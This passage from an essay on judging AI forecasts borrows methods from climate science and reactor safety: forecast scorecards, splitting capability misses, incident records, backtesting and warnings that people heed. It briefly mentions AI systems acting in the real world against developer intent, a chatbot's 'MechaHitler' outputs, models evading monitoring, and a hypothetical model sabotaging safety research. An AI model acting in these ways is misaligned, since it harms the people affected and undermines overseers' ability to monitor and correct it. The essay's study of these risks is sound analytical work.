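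Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse of its models from medium to high, which it did. Events with a 30% chance often happen, so one case proves little, but many forecasters had explained that they didn't expect AI to give novices much real help with such weapons. A question about AI's power to persuade had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework during the year.

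The State of AI Report, an annual review, also grades its own predictions. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Hausfather and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each climate projection with the assumption of no change. For AI, that baseline would be too easy to beat, because everyone expects test scores to rise. A forecast that extends the latest trend would be a more useful baseline.

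### Splitting a capability miss

The climate method can be adapted to a forecast of AI capability. In place of temperature per unit of forcing, one could use

implied response = doublings of the time horizon / tenfold increases in training computation

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster expects training computation to grow 100-fold in two years and the time horizon to double three times with each tenfold increase in computation.

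| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training computation | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| Tenfold increases | 2 | 1.5 |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 6 | 4 |
| Doublings per tenfold increase | 3 | 2.67 |
| Time horizon, starting from one hour | 64 hours | 16 hours |

The forecast was two doublings too high. Companies added half a tenfold increase in computation less than expected, which accounts for 1.5 of the missing doublings at the forecast rate of three per tenfold increase. The other half doubling is missing because each of the 1.5 tenfold increases that did occur produced about 0.33 fewer doublings than forecast. Three-quarters of the error therefore came from overestimating investment in chips. The forecaster was nearly right about how computation affects AI, just as Hansen's model was better than its temperature projections suggest.

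With real data, the calculation would be much less precise. Outsiders might know only that computation had grown between tenfold and 100-fold. Four doublings would then imply between two and four doublings per tenfold increase in computation, and nobody could say whether the forecast of three was too high or too low. Uncertainty about aerosols affects the implied TCR in the same way, though less severely.

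Effective compute, which also counts the gains from better algorithms, would be a worse measure of the driver. Researchers measure those gains by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same capability, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that effective compute can't be defined without choosing a measure of capability. Testing how capability responds to effective compute would therefore be partly circular, as if climate scientists estimated the concentration of carbon dioxide from the temperature and then tested how temperature responds to it.

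AI that does research also affects the driver of its own progress. If models improve more with added computation than expected, they help to improve algorithms sooner, and the driver grows faster too. A forecaster would then record errors in both the driver and the response, although both came from underestimating the response.

### What a good record on dates leaves untested

Suppose two forecasters agree on when AI will automate research, but one puts the chance of catastrophe afterwards at 1% and the other at 50%. If their dates prove correct, their record still gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Epoch AI's results show a similar problem with timing. People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the questions for 2025 as people who expected it later, so the one-year predictions couldn't show whose view of timing was better, let alone whose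 view of danger.

Better forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive improve one factor in the calculation. If evidence raises the chance of such AI by 2035 from 50% to 90%, any estimate of the chance of catastrophe by that year rises 1.8-fold. But the chance of catastrophe given such AI could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, so the overall chance could be anywhere from 0.09% to 45%.

On Parker's view, showing that a model is adequate for predicting test scores doesn't show that it can predict whether AI will seek power, whether companies will notice or whether governments will respond. Past forecasts give some reason for pessimism about predicting government responses. The survey and *AI 2027* both overestimated how much public attention AI would get, and *AI 2027* was also wrong about the Chinese government. Forecasters have been worse at predicting people's decisions than test scores,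 and any path to catastrophe includes many such decisions.

### Near misses and incident records

Where disasters are rare, safety engineers study near misses. After the fire at Browns Ferry, for example, Rasmussen's team could use its model of the reactor to estimate how close the core had come to melting.

AI companies have begun to publish reports of similar events. In October 2026 Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists 20 visa forms submitted through a US government website and a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved killing. These cases are direct evidence that an AI system can act on the real world when its developers don't intend it to, which is an early step in most stories about loss of control.

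Turning these incidents into a probability is much harder. A list of incidents is of little use without the number of runs, because 20 mistaken forms would be a rate of one in 500 if there were 10,000 runs, but one in 500,000 if there were ten million. Companies that look harder for incidents also find more of them. And there is no accepted event tree that leads from a false police tip to a catastrophe, so nobody can do for this incident what Rasmussen's team did for the fire. Incident records also leave out failures that nobody noticed, and Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that hide the error.

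It can also be unclear whether an event counts against a prediction. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened or insulted users without prompting. Then Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked some, but not all, of this behaviour, and the AI Futures Project couldn't decide whether it counted against the prediction.

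Incident records can still test parts of a model. If a model implies that attempts to evade monitoring will become ten times as common with the next generation of AI, and careful monitoring finds no increase, that is evidence against the model.

### Backtesting

In a backtest, researchers give a model only the information available at a past date and check whether it predicts what came next. They don't have to wait for future events to test the model, which is a great advantage in a field that moves as fast as AI. For example, a modeller could use data up to the end of 2023 to predict the time horizons of 2026, or run a cybercrime model with the AI systems of 2023 and compare its predictions with the losses recorded since.

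A backtest's weakness is that the modeller already knows the answer. Even a modeller who tries to be fair will tend to drop the versions that fail, which is why Hausfather and colleagues used projections that scientists had published beforehand. A backtest is more convincing if the modeller fixes the equations first and somebody else holds the later data.

Backtesting can rule out only extreme models of catastrophe. The forum participant who said that a model shouldn't imply that AI killed everyone in 1982 was proposing such a test. A model that gives a 50% chance of extinction in each of the past five years implies that people had only a 3% chance of surviving them, so it is hard to believe. At 10% a year the chance of survival is 59%, so everyone's survival hardly counts against the model. Most people who fear AI also think the danger lies in systems more capable than those of the past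 five years, so their models would pass easily. A correct forecast of extinction also couldn't be confirmed, because nobody would be left to record that it had come true.

### Warnings that people heed

Thompson and Smith advise modellers to ask whether a system responds to forecasts about it. Governments and companies do, unlike the weather. Lifland and colleagues ended their November forecast with a call to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If governments agreed, the dates in the forecast would probably turn out wrong, even though the forecast had succeeded as a warning.

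Those dates assume that nobody slows development down, but stating that condition does not solve this problem in practice. If development were paused, the forecast could not be judged right or wrong, because its condition would not have been met. The same is true of most climate projections, but researchers can still test how a climate model responds to forcing. Hansen's scenarios A and B assumed growth in halocarbons that did not happen, partly because governments limited CFCs under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. Other gases still warmed the planet, so Hausfather and colleagues could use the forcing that did occur and compare the model's response with the observed warming.

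An AI catastrophe may offer no such partial result. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the view that advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe this decade and the view that it has no chance. If the decade passes safely without any precautions, the probability that the first view is right falls from 50% to 44%. If people take precautions that, on the first view, cut the danger to 1%, a safe decade lowers that probability only to 49.7%. The safe outcome would then be almost no help in deciding whether the precautions had worked or had been unnecessary.

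Evidence from before people intervened could help test AI forecasts. If testers catch a model sabotaging safety research and the company cancels its release, no catastrophe occurs, but the sabotage still happened. A forecaster who predicted how often models of that ability would attempt sabotage could be scored on that prediction, whatever the company did next.
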